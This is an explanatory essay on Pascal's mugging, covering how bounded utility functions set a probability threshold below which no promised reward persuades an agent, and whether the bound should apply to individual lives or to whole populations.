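# Bounded utility functions as a defence against Pascal's mugging

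## What is the problem that a bounded utility function is meant to solve?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. A stranger asks for a small sum of money and promises, without evidence, a reward so large that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to outweigh the loss. The standard rule is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products, and by that rule it seems right to pay him. One defence is to keep the rule but use a bounded utility function, a scale of value with a ceiling and usually a floor. No promised reward can then be worth more than a fixed amount, so a sufficiently unlikely one does not justify paying.

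Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that one should bet on God's existence because the possible gain is infinite. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Even the far smaller number 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) more than seven trillion layers high. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a short dialogue that credits Yudkowsky with the name, replaces the threat with a promise and makes Pascal himself the victim. It is the usual version of the story.

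### The mugging

In Bostrom's story, a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, the mugger will bring back double tomorrow. Pascal declines, and declines again at ten times the value. Asked how likely it is that the mugger will keep his word, Pascal guesses 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. This would be a good bet if the odds stayed the same. But Pascal replies that although there may be a 1-in-1,000 chance of seeing 100 livres tomorrow, the chance of seeing 20,000 is much lower, because he doubts the mugger has that much money.

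So far the arithmetic matches common sense. The mugger now claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can deliver any finite amount of good. Pascal puts the chance that he has such powers at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that he has them and will also keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days in exchange for one, a surplus of 99. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and gives up his wallet.

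Pascal could try to rescue his earlier answer by insisting that the chance of the mugger keeping his promise shrinks with every rise in the offer. Petra Kosonen's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), mentions two proposals along these lines. Peter Baumann argued that the probability should fall faster than the value of the promise rises. Robin Hanson suggested that, since a great many people cannot all have total control over one another's existence, anyone's credence in having such control should drop in proportion to the number affected. Hanson's penalty applies to Yudkowsky's threat and to the crowd of orphans that Bostrom's mugger adds at the end. Kosonen observes that it is less effective against a promise to lengthen Pascal's own life, because having power over one's own future self is not very surprising.

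Yudkowsky had a more general reason to doubt that a promise's improbability grows as fast as its stake. Common ways of making Occam's razor precise penalise a hypothesis according to the length of the shortest program that describes it, and a very short program can describe an astronomically large number. The stake can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks. He was partly worried about artificial agents, because a person would dismiss the stranger, but a machine built to follow the expected-utility calculation literally would act on it. The probabilistic replies may still be right about particular muggers, but to work in general they need the probability to fall fast enough for every promise anyone could make. If someone with an unbounded utility function grants the stranger a fixed chance, however small, of delivering whatever he names, he can always name a stake large enough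 that paying him has the higher expected utility.

### The sum that Pascal accepts

A prospect is an option set out as a list of possible outcomes with the probability of each. A utility function *u* gives every outcome a number, higher for better or more preferred outcomes. The expected utility of a prospect is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

Expected utility theory is the view that a rational agent picks the prospect with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker is dry but encumbered whatever the weather (utility 5). Without it, the walker is wet if it rains (utility 0) and dry and unencumbered if it doesn't (utility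 10). Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take it.

One argument for maximising expected utility is that it works well in the long run, since over many trials the average result is very likely to be close to the expected one. This argument doesn't help in Pascal's case. At odds of one in 10 quadrillion, nobody meets enough muggers for the average to get close to the expected result, and a person who paid every mugger would almost certainly die poorer and no happier. The other main argument derives the rule from axioms of consistent preference and does not depend on repetition.

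Comparisons between prospects depend on the relative spacing of the utilities as well as their order. Suppose the same three outcomes have utilities 4 (encumbered), 2 (wet) and 8 (free). Their order is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the advice changes. The choice of zero and unit makes no difference, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number or adding a constant to all of them preserves every comparison between prospects. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. A ceiling of 1 and a ceiling of 1,000 may therefore describe the same agent. But whether a ceiling exists is not a matter of convention, because no such rescaling can turn a capped function into an uncapped one.

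### Utility, welfare and value

For Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, "utility" meant pleasure or happiness, and people still use it loosely for welfare, or how well a person's life goes for them. Most decision theorists now treat it as a measure of preference, including preference between uncertain prospects. John Broome instead takes it to measure how good outcomes are. Moral value, the goodness of an outcome for the world as a whole, is a separate notion, which a person's utilities may or may not track.

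Bostrom's Pascal does not distinguish between the number of happy days, their goodness and their utility. His utility function adds up happy days, he considers 2,000 of them twice as good as 1,000, and he does not believe in risk aversion. Someone else might agree that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000 but assign them less than twice the utility.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) describes two different opinions that a bound on utility can express. The first is about value itself, and holds that past some point, more of a good thing barely makes the outcome better. They cite Bernard Williams for the classic statement of this view about extra years of life. They doubt the view even in that case, and find it less plausible for other goods. On the most natural reading of utilitarianism, for instance, improving the lives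 of *n* people by a given amount is *n* times as good as improving one life by that amount, however large *n* is.

The second opinion is about risk. On the standard account, a risk-averse agent prefers a sure payoff to a gamble with the same average payoff. For example, it prefers saving 10 lives for certain to an even chance of saving 9 or 11. Expected utility theory represents this preference with a concave utility function, in which each further unit of value adds less utility than the one before. If the function is concave enough, utility has a ceiling even though value has none. An agent with such a function can hold that a trillion happy lives are a trillion times as good as one and still turn down a very small chance of a trillion.

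The second reading depends on accepting that account of risk. Lara Buchak's rival theory, risk-weighted expected utility, uses the utility function to describe outcomes and represents attitudes to risk with a separate function *r* that transforms the probabilities. A chance *p* of a payoff *y* is then worth r(p)u(y). Since r(p) is above zero, this product grows without limit whenever *u* does, so a mugger can still succeed by promising a large enough payoff. Beckstead and Thomas note that, on Buchak's theory, a bound is more naturally a claim about how good outcomes can be. Others suspect that the two readings were never distinct. Broome thinks "how much better?" is at best ambiguous until expected value theory gives it a meaning. Someone who then defines it by the choices one ought to make between gambles cannot separate bounded utility from bounded value.

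### Unbounded, infinite and merely flattening

A utility function is bounded above if no outcome's utility exceeds some fixed number, and bounded below if no outcome's utility falls below some fixed number. Kosonen defines boundedness as both, so that for some number *M*, every outcome has a utility between −*M* and *M*. The upper bound matters against promises like the one in Bostrom's dialogue, and the lower bound against threats like the one Yudkowsky describes.

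An unbounded utility function need not assign infinite utility to any outcome, just as the whole numbers have no largest member although each is finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) distinguishes infinite utilities from unbounded finite ones in a companion entry on rivals to expected utility. In Pascal's Wager, a single outcome, eternal life with God, has infinite utility. In the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, every prize is finite, but there are infinitely many prizes and their probability-weighted sum, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, is infinite.

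The mugging involves only one finite prize and one finite probability, so familiar objections to Pascal's Wager don't apply to it. One such objection is that there are many possible gods with conflicting demands, whose infinite rewards seem to cancel out because all infinities look alike. Finite rewards don't cancel out in this way, because any small difference between them remains. When Pascal voices his doubts about infinity, Bostrom's mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite".

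Diminishing returns alone are not enough protection against the mugger. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that the richer a person is, the less each extra coin is worth to them, which gives the St Petersburg gamble a finite value when the prizes are money. But utility can grow ever more slowly without approaching a ceiling, as the logarithm does. We can compare three utility functions for *n* happy days: Pascal's own scale, the base-10 logarithm of 1 + *n*, and the capped function *n*/(1 + *n*), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. In each case, the chance that the mugger delivers is 10⁻¹⁶.

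| Option | Utility = n | Utility = log₁₀(1 + n) | Utility = n/(1 + n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the wallet (one happy day for certain) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Pay for a promise of 10¹⁸ days | 100 | 0.0000000000000018 | just under 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Pay for a promise of 10^(10¹⁶) days | 10^(10¹⁶ − 16) | 1 | just under 10⁻¹⁶ |

The logarithmic agent refuses the offer that Pascal accepted, and by a huge margin, but the mugger can change its mind by promising a bigger number. A 1 followed by 10 quadrillion zeros is enough, and Yudkowsky's 3^^^^3, which takes six characters to write, is far larger. No number would persuade the agent in the last column. Bostrom's mugger seems aware that he could still persuade a risk-averse agent like the logarithmic one, since he remarks that he does not strictly need Pascal to reject risk aversion, though it makes things easier.

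The economist Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the St Petersburg problem can be recreated whenever utility is unbounded, because someone can design a gamble whose prizes grow fast enough to make expected utility infinite. With a base-2 logarithm, for example, if the *n*th prize is 2^(2ⁿ), it has utility 2ⁿ and probability 1/2ⁿ, so each prize adds 1 to the sum. The logarithm is concave, so concavity alone doesn't guarantee a bound. The extra utility of each further unit must also fall quickly enough for total utility to stay under some fixed number.

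### Fanaticism

The general view behind Pascal's surrender is called fanaticism. It holds that for any finite payoff *x* and any probability *p* above zero, however small, there is some finite payoff *y* such that a chance *p* of *y* (and otherwise nothing) is better than getting *x* for certain. Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness, since other writers have used "fanaticism" for several related ideas.

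*Tiny probabilities of great value*, an online introduction to the subject, uses a choice between charities to show how quickly ordinary reasoning leads to the problem. One charity saves a single life for certain, and the other has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves 10 lives on average, and plenty of people would choose it. But a charity with a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives also saves 10 on average, and choosing it over the first means letting a person die for a chance that will almost certainly save no one.

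The sacrifice can also be large. In Kosonen's sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. Heads creates an immense number of happy planets, and tails condemns everyone on Earth to fifty years of excruciating pain, after which Satan returns with the same offer. Pascal learns that the chance of heads ever coming up is one in Graham's number, which is too large to write out in digits. He accepts anyway and looks forward to the next visit, because Satan has promised a million times Graham's number of planets.

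An expected utility maximiser is fanatical if and only if their utility function is unbounded above. Beckstead and Thomas give a short proof for expected value, which carries over to utility. Let the utility of getting nothing be zero, so that a chance *p* of *y* has expected utility p × u(y), and let *x* be any good payoff.

Suppose first that utility has no upper bound. Then for any probability *p* above zero, there is a payoff *y* more than 1/p times as good as *x*. So p × u(y) is greater than u(x), and a gamble with probability *p* of yielding *y* beats getting *x* for certain. This holds for any *x* and *p*, so the agent is fanatical.

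Suppose instead that the agent is fanatical. Then for any number *n* greater than 1, there is a payoff *y* such that the agent prefers a 1/n chance of *y* to getting *x* for certain. So u(y)/n is greater than u(x), which makes *y* more than *n* times as good as *x*. Because this holds for every *n*, utility has no upper bound.

The proof implies that someone who wants to reject fanaticism must either cap utility or stop maximising expected utility. Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, chose the second option in a 1714 letter, proposing to treat very small probabilities as zero. Capping utility preserves the rule of maximising expected utility, but has a drawback that Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, meaning that for some payoffs no increase in size can make up for a slight drop in probability.

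## How does a bound stop the mugger, and which offers still get through?

Bostrom's mugger wins by raising the reward until it makes up for its improbability. A bound on utility limits how much a reward of any size can add. To find the limit, start from the position Pascal would be in if he handed over his wallet and got nothing back, and call its utility u₀. Let *M* be the ceiling and *p* the probability that the mugger delivers. The expected utility of paying is

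(1 − p) × u₀ + p × u(reward) = u₀ + p × [u(reward) − u₀]

No reward has a utility above *M*, so paying is worth at most u₀ + p × (M − u₀). Let *c* be the utility of the price, meaning the difference it makes to keep the wallet for certain. Keeping it is worth u₀ + c, so Pascal refuses whenever

p × (M − u₀) < c

Dividing both sides by the distance to the ceiling gives p < c/(M − u₀). The right-hand side is the refusal threshold, the probability below which an agent won't pay a given price whatever the other side promises. The size of the reward doesn't appear in it. (A floor limits the force of a threat in much the same way.)

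Since the unit of utility is arbitrary, the threshold depends not on the height of the ceiling alone but on how many times larger the distance to it is than the price. If the distance is a million times larger, the threshold is one in a million. Beckstead and Thomas also define a bound in relative terms: there is some payoff *x* and some number *n* such that no payoff is more than *n* times as good as *x*. If *x* is the price, the threshold is at least 1/*n*.

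Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise, and Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. At those odds, he can refuse every promise if the upper bound on his utility is above its current level by less than 10¹⁶ times the value of that day. If 30,000 happy days (about 82 years) count as one good life, 10¹⁶ happy days is about 330 billion good lives, so a bound can be very high by everyday standards and still protect him.

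The probability threshold below which a bounded agent refuses to pay is lower when the price is lower. By contrast, someone who follows Nicolaus Bernoulli's advice to treat very small probabilities as zero ignores a one-in-a-quadrillion chance even if it is free. A bounded agent will pay something for that chance because, as Kosonen points out, even a tiny chance of reaching the utility ceiling has some value.

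### Three functions with the same ceiling

The capped function *n*/(1 + *n*), which stopped the mugger in the earlier comparison of utility functions for happy days, would also reject almost everyone else's offers. It gives one happy day a utility of 0.5, half its upper limit. An agent with this function would turn down a 49% chance of a million happy years to keep a single happy day. A usable function needs a scale, a number *k* that sets how much good it takes to get substantially closer to the limit.

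Let *n* be the number of good lives that a choice brings about, and let *k* be 10¹⁰, or ten billion, somewhat more than the number of people now alive. Each of the following functions starts at 0 and has a ceiling of 1:

- Truncated linear, min(n/k, 1). Every life adds the same amount until there are ten billion, and after that further lives add nothing.
- Exponential, 1 − e^(−n/k). Each life adds an amount proportional to the distance that remains.
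- Hyperbolic, n/(n + k). This has the same form as the function for happy days, with a larger scale and a slower approach to the ceiling.

| Number of good lives | Truncated linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 billion | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 10 billion | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 100 billion | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.91 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | just under 1 | 0.99 |

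Suppose the agent starts from *n* = 0 and the mugger asks for something worth 0.001 lives. The five dollars that Yudkowsky's stranger demands would be worth this much if a charity could save a life for 5,000 dollars. The distance to the ceiling is then 1 and the price has a utility of 10⁻¹³, so the refusal threshold is 10⁻¹³, or one in ten trillion, for all three functions. Starting from a world that already contains much good would change both the distance to the ceiling and the utility of the price.

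The exponential and hyperbolic thresholds differ from 10⁻¹³ by less than one part in a trillion because all three curves begin with the same slope. Near zero, each life adds 1/k, so the threshold for giving up a small number of lives, *c*, is about c/k, whatever the curve's later shape. In effect, *k* is the bound measured in lives, if every life counted as much as the first.

The threshold is inversely proportional to the scale *k*. For the same price, it is one in a billion when *k* is one million lives and 10⁻²³ when *k* is 10²⁰ lives, so the mugger needs far less credibility to succeed at the larger scale.

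### Offers that get through

An agent with *k* = 10¹⁰ who gives the mugger a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of keeping his word will pay if he promises a little over ten million lives. A large enough promise has an expected utility of nearly 10⁻¹⁰ for her, about a thousand times the utility of the price, so she would pay up to about one whole life for it.

The next table gives the smallest promise that each agent would accept in return for 0.001 lives.

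| Chance that the mugger delivers | Truncated linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 million lives | 10 million | 10 million |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 billion | 1.05 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 5 billion | 6.9 billion | 10 billion |
| 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 9.1 billion | 24 billion | 100 billion |
| 0.9 × 10⁻¹³ | none is enough | none is enough | none is enough |

At probabilities well above the threshold, the agents behave almost exactly like someone who multiplies lives by probabilities. As the probability falls towards the threshold, the promise needed to persuade them grows sharply, and below the threshold no promise is large enough.

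The same thing happens with respectable offers. To an agent with *k* = 10¹⁰, saving one person for certain has a utility of about 10⁻¹⁰. The long-shot charity in *Tiny probabilities of great value* has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people, which is worth only 10⁻²⁶ to her. She rejects it because the certain rescue is worth ten quadrillion times as much.

But she would still give up the sure life for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten billion people. The truncated agent values that chance at ten times the sure life, the exponential agent at 6.3 times and the hyperbolic agent at 5 times. This bound is therefore too high for anyone who thinks it is wrong to let a person die for a one-in-a-billion chance. To rule the choice out, the ceiling would have to be less than a billion times as good as saving one life.

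*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a post on the forum LessWrong defending bounded utility, therefore overstates its case when it claims that muggers cannot exploit an agent with a bounded utility function. She is safe from any mugger whose probability of delivering is below the threshold for the price he asks. A mugger with a better reputation can still take something from her, but only up to a limit.

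Kosonen says that a bounded agent at least wouldn't lose all their money, but adds in a footnote that this may be false if the mugger keeps coming back with the same offer. Whether the agent would then lose everything depends on how the offers are related.

Suppose that every promise depends on the same fact, whether this stranger has the powers he claims, and that the agent's credence in it stays at 10⁻¹⁰. If he does have them, all his promises together can't raise her utility by more than her full distance from the ceiling. She makes each payment only if the utility she gives up is at most 10⁻¹⁰ times what the new promise would add. Her payments therefore total at most 10⁻¹⁰ of that distance, or about one life. Once he has promised enough to bring her close to the ceiling, further promises can add almost nothing.

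There is no such limit if a new stranger turns up each time, with his own independent one-in-ten-billion chance of being honest. A thousand strangers could each take almost a life's worth from her, and she would have given up nearly a thousand lives for a one-in-ten-million chance that any of them was honest. Each exchange would be worthwhile by her own standards, as it would be for an unbounded agent, and the bound only limits how much she gives up each time.

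### What curvature decides

Curvature is how quickly the utility of each extra unit of good shrinks as the total approaches the bound. It doesn't affect the threshold when the price is small, but it matters a great deal when the amounts at stake are comparable to *k*.

Suppose someone must choose between ten billion good lives for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of a trillion and a 10% chance of none. The gamble averages 900 billion lives, 90 times as many.

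| | 10 billion lives for certain | 90% chance of 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated linear | 1 | 0.90 |
| Exponential | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The truncated agent takes the certain ten billion lives, and the other two gamble. To her, no outcome is better than ten billion lives, so taking a risk can only make things worse. She would refuse a 99.9999% chance of a trillion lives for the same reason. The exponential agent would accept any chance of a trillion lives above about 63%, and the hyperbolic agent any chance above about 50.5%.

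The truncated agent is less cautious than the other two when the outcomes are below ten billion lives, because her utility function is a straight line up to that point and she is indifferent to risk. Offered five billion lives for certain or a 55% chance of ten billion, she gambles, since the gamble has an expected utility of 0.55 and the certain option 0.5. The other two agents take the sure five billion, which gives the exponential agent 0.39 rather than 0.35 and the hyperbolic agent 0.33 rather than 0.275. A function that stays straight for longer has to bend more sharply at the ceiling, and the agent's caution is concentrated there.

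The exponential and hyperbolic functions have the same ceiling and the same starting slope, but they lead to different choices closer to the ceiling. If the choice is between 100 billion lives for certain and a 95% chance of ten trillion, the exponential agent takes the certain option, because it already brings her within 0.005% of the ceiling. The hyperbolic agent gambles, because the certain option would leave her 9% short of it. Since both agents give the mugger the same answer, the mugging case gives no reason to prefer either function.

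The truncated function has a defect that the other two lack. It gives ten billion lives and a trillion lives the same utility, so an agent who uses it has no preference between them even when both are certain. Kosonen requires a function from total welfare to utility to count more welfare as always better. On her account, the function must keep rising, while the amount each further unit adds tends to zero. The exponential and hyperbolic functions meet this condition. They rank certain outcomes exactly as an unbounded count of lives would, and differ from it only in how they rank gambles.

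### Does a high bound leave the mugger in business?

Critics of bounded utility often say that it only moves the problem. In *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant objects that the bounds are arbitrary and that the mugging will still work "perfectly well" if they are wide enough. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argues that a bound of practical size looks like scope insensitivity, the failure to care more about a problem when it affects more people, while a bound so large that it takes rows of arrows to write is indistinguishable in practice from no bound at all. The post's author replied that the post wasn't meant to be practical and that the bound was very high, above the author's hopes for a future in which advanced AI turns out well, but probably not wildly above them.

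The objection is correct about high bounds. If *k* were 3^^^3, the threshold for a payment worth 0.001 lives would be 0.001/3^^^3, and nobody could defend a credence that low about a stranger in an alley. Bostrom's mugger already mocks Pascal for a credence of one in a quadrillion, saying that Pascal must be very confident of his ability to tell a liar from an honest man. An agent with this bound would pay Yudkowsky's stranger, just as she would if her utility were unbounded.

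Kosonen similarly points out that Satan's coin toss can trap Pascal even if his utility function is bounded, as long as the upper bound is very high and the lower bound very low.

Kosonen also considers whether the size of the universe could supply the bound. If there were a limit to how many people could ever exist, and to how well each could fare, total welfare would be bounded even if every life counted equally. An agent who valued total welfare would then not be fanatical by the strict definition, because some probabilities would be too small for any possible payoff to make up for. But if the limit were 10⁴⁰ lives, say, Pascal would give up something worth 0.001 lives for any chance above 10⁻⁴³ of the largest payoff, so he would still pay the mugger. Kosonen argues that an intuitively adequate answer requires a utility function that flattens well before the largest populations that might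 exist.

The other half of the dilemma is less convincing because it ignores the cases in between. Under the exponential function, once one group of *m* lives has been added, a second group of the same size counts for e^(−m/k) times as much as the first. In the table below, the mugger asks for 0.001 lives, and Pascal's credence in the offer is 10⁻¹⁶.

| Scale *k* | Second million lives, relative to the first | Second ten billion, relative to the first | Refusal threshold | Does the agent refuse? |
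|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ lives | 37% | almost nothing | 10⁻⁹ | yes |
| 10¹⁰ lives | 99.99% | 37% | 10⁻¹³ | yes |
| 10¹⁴ lives | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 10⁻¹⁷ | no |
| 10⁵⁰ lives | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 10⁻⁵³ | no |

An agent whose bounded utility function has a scale of ten billion lives would choose between charities almost exactly as someone with no bound would, as long as no more than millions of lives were at stake. She would still refuse the mugger, whose offer would fall short by a factor of a thousand. So a bound can stop the mugger without making the agent insensitive to the numbers people normally deal with.

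The commenter is right, however, that the bound has a drawback. *k* sets both where further lives begin to count for less and how improbable a promise must be before the agent can ignore it. If *k* is 10¹² lives, the second ten billion count 99% as much as the first, and the threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ is still high enough for the agent to refuse Pascal's mugger. But someone who wants the second trillion lives to count 99% as much as the first needs a *k* of around 10¹⁴, and the agent then gives the mugger the 0.001 lives. The refusal rule doesn't settle whether there is a principled way to choose *k*.

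### The offer that a bound always defeats

Baumann (2009), replying to Bostrom in the same issue of *Analysis*, points out that the mugger says how many happy days he is offering only after Pascal has estimated the probability of the mugger keeping any promise at all. If Pascal's utility function is unbounded, the mugger can therefore always pick a number large enough to make the offer worth accepting.

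A bound defeats this strategy because once Pascal names a probability below his threshold for giving up the wallet, no number the mugger then chooses is large enough. Take a Pascal with *k* = 10¹⁰ lives who, as before, counts 30,000 happy days as a life. One day is then worth about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is his threshold for giving up the wallet. His credence of 10⁻¹⁶ is about 33 times too low. Bostrom's offer of 10¹⁸ days falls short by this factor, and so does an offer of 3^^^^3 days.

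Kosonen describes two variations that involve infinity. In one, the mugger promises to help infinitely many orphans. A bounded function gives this outcome a utility no higher than the ceiling, so the threshold is the same as for any other vast promise. In the other, he offers a St Petersburg gamble with orphans as the prizes, starting with a 1/2 chance of helping two. If each orphan counts equally, the expected payoff is infinite at any credence above zero.

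To a bounded agent, this offer is much worse than a plain promise of a trillion. Suppose the agent has the truncated function and counts helping an orphan as one good life. Each of the first 33 prizes adds 1/k to the expected utility, because the prize doubles as its probability halves. The prizes from the 34th onwards are all above ten billion and all have a utility of 1, so together they add only their combined probability, about 1.16/k. The whole gamble is therefore worth roughly 34 lives. If the agent were certain that the mugger was honest, she would not give up 35 lives for it. If she were unsure, she would give up 0.001 lives only if she thought the chance that he was honest was above about 1 in 34,000.

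The mugger can still ask for less money or make himself more believable. With the Pascal whose threshold is 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁵, he could cut his price to 3% of the wallet, about a third of a livre, or keep the price and produce evidence that raises Pascal's credence to about one in 300 trillion. Either would require more of him than naming a larger number.

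## Is it enough to cap the value of a life, or must the value of a population be capped too?

Bostrom's mugger first offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, and later adds help for a great many orphans. The first offer gives a vast amount of welfare to one person, while the second gives ordinary amounts to a vast number of people. The two can be compared by counting 30,000 happy days as one life, but someone could believe that the value of a life is capped and the value of a population is not, or the reverse.

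*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* quotes a reader's comment on an idea from an earlier post by the same author, that each additional person adds less utility than the last. The reader observed that this view stops a mugger who wants five dollars to create a crowd of happy copies of a woman called Alice, but not one who wants five dollars to create a single Alice and give her an astronomical amount of utility. The author agrees, but adds that both creating more people and giving one person more utility seem to approach an optimum when one tries to imagine a utopia. This is one person's introspection, and the author accepts that other people's values may have a different structure.

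In the table below, "refuses" means the agent turns down any offer whose probability is below the refusal threshold. "Pays" means the agent accepts an offer at any probability above zero if the promise is large enough.

| Where the cap applies | Vast welfare for one person | Ordinary welfare for a vast number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's welfare only | refuses | pays |
| The value of numbers only | pays | refuses |
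| Each person's welfare and the value of numbers | refuses | refuses |
| The value of the total | refuses | refuses |

### Enormous welfare for one person

In principle, someone could live for any length of time at a constant level of bliss. Kosonen points out that the value of a life can therefore be capped only if further happy years add less value the more happy years the person has already had.

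The decline can be very slow. If each happy year adds 99.99% as much value as the year before, the eightieth year counts about 99% as much as the first, so the cap makes almost no difference to lives of ordinary length. But even an endless happy life would be worth only 10,000 times its first year. However long Pascal already expects to live, one more happy day is worth about one 3.65-millionth of all the value that further years could add. So he would refuse to give up a day's worth of happiness for any number of extra days if the chance of getting them were below one in 3.65 million, and he gives the mugger only a one in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise.

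The classic argument that extra happy years add less to the value of a life is Bernard Williams's, in chapter 6 of *Problems of the Self* (1973). Williams discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who has taken an elixir of life and has been 42 years old for three centuries. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything, and she refuses to take the elixir again. Williams thinks this would happen to anyone, given enough time. In his view, people have a reason to go on living because they have desires that aren't conditional on being alive, such as the desire to finish a piece of work. Someone whose character stays the same will eventually have done and felt everything that could matter to a person like her. If her character keeps changing so that new things matter, it is unclear why she should look forward to that later person's life as her own.

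If Williams is right, extra years eventually become worthless or worse, which is a stronger conclusion than a cap requires. But his argument concerns only the length of a life, so the mugger could instead offer eighty years of inconceivable bliss. He could also specify that every day he is promising will be happy, which rules out boredom. Pascal would then have to rely on the other half of Williams's argument and claim that whoever was still happy after 10¹⁸ days would no longer be him in the sense that matters. That claim is much more contested than the claim that immortality would be dull.

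Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the value of happy years is bounded, and they are even more sceptical that the badness of suffering is, since additional years of a bad life "do not seem to diminish in their badness". Williams's argument doesn't help here, because although a person can run out of things to enjoy, the thousandth year of agony doesn't seem to hurt less than the first.

Another option is to let a person's welfare grow without limit and cap only the utility that measures how good gambles are for that person. Kosonen notes that this requires a measure of welfare that is independent of gambles. Without either cap, fanaticism holds within a single life, which Kosonen calls Prudential Fanaticism.

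### Capped lives still add up

A cap on his own welfare is enough to protect a Pascal who cares only about himself, but not one who also cares about orphans. Suppose that no life can be worth more than 1 and that Pascal values a population by adding up its lives. At a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, a promise of ten trillion of the best possible lives is worth 0.001 lives to him, and a promise of 100 trillion is worth ten times as much. A mugger who asks for something Pascal values at 0.001 lives can therefore succeed by promising more than ten trillion such lives.

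Giving extra weight to people who are badly off doesn't help either. Kosonen considers a version of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This version assigns each person a number that rises more and more slowly as their welfare increases, then adds up the numbers. Even if each person's number is capped, the total can grow without limit because there is no limit to how many people might exist.

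### Views on which extra lives add less

Anyone who caps the value of a population must explain why the trillionth happy life should add less than the first. Population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, offers several views on which it does. These were mostly responses to Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion rather than to Pascal's mugging. The conclusion, which follows from total utilitarianism, is that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better, because its total welfare is higher.

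Average utilitarianism avoids this by ranking populations by their average welfare, but it can give implausible results for small ones. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, uses Parfit's example of Adam and Eve, who each have a life worth 100 and could create a hundred people with lives worth 99. Doing so would lower the average to about 99, so the average view implies that it would be wrong, even though it doesn't seem wrong.

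Thomas Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, proposed a compromise on which adding people has more value when the population is small than when it is large. Sider reports that Hurka drew an analogy with endangered species, whose last few members people go to great lengths to save simply because there are so few. Views like Hurka's, called variable-value views, approximate total utilitarianism when the population is small and average utilitarianism when it is large.

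Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, set out the mathematical form of these views. If *n* people all have the same welfare, the value of the population is that welfare multiplied by f(n), where *f* is a "dampening function" that never falls as *n* grows. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng extended this to unequal populations by using their average welfare:

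V = f(n) × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)/n

Here w₁ is the first person's welfare, w₂ the second's, and so on. If f(n) = n, the formula gives total utilitarianism, and if f(n) is constant, it gives average utilitarianism.

A view of this form can let extra lives count for less without capping their combined value. With f(n) = √n, the second million lives add only 41% as much as the first million, but the mugger can still win by promising more people. Only a dampening function with a ceiling can stop him. Bossert and colleagues note that Ng's formula avoids the Repugnant Conclusion if and only if *f* has such a ceiling. Anyone who adopts the formula to escape that conclusion therefore also caps the value of numbers.

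This cap does not stop a mugger who promises to improve Alice's life. Suppose that f(n) = k(1 − e^(−n/k)) with *k* at ten billion, and that ten billion people each have one good life's worth of welfare. Adding more people with the same welfare can never increase the value of the world by more than about 58%. But improving Alice's life doesn't change the number of people, so each unit of welfare still counts for f(n)/n, or about 0.63. The same factor applies to the welfare the mugger takes as payment, so it cancels out. For a fixed number of people, the formula ranks prospects exactly as total utilitarianism does. Unless Alice's welfare has a ceiling of its own, the mugger can always promise her enough to justify paying him.

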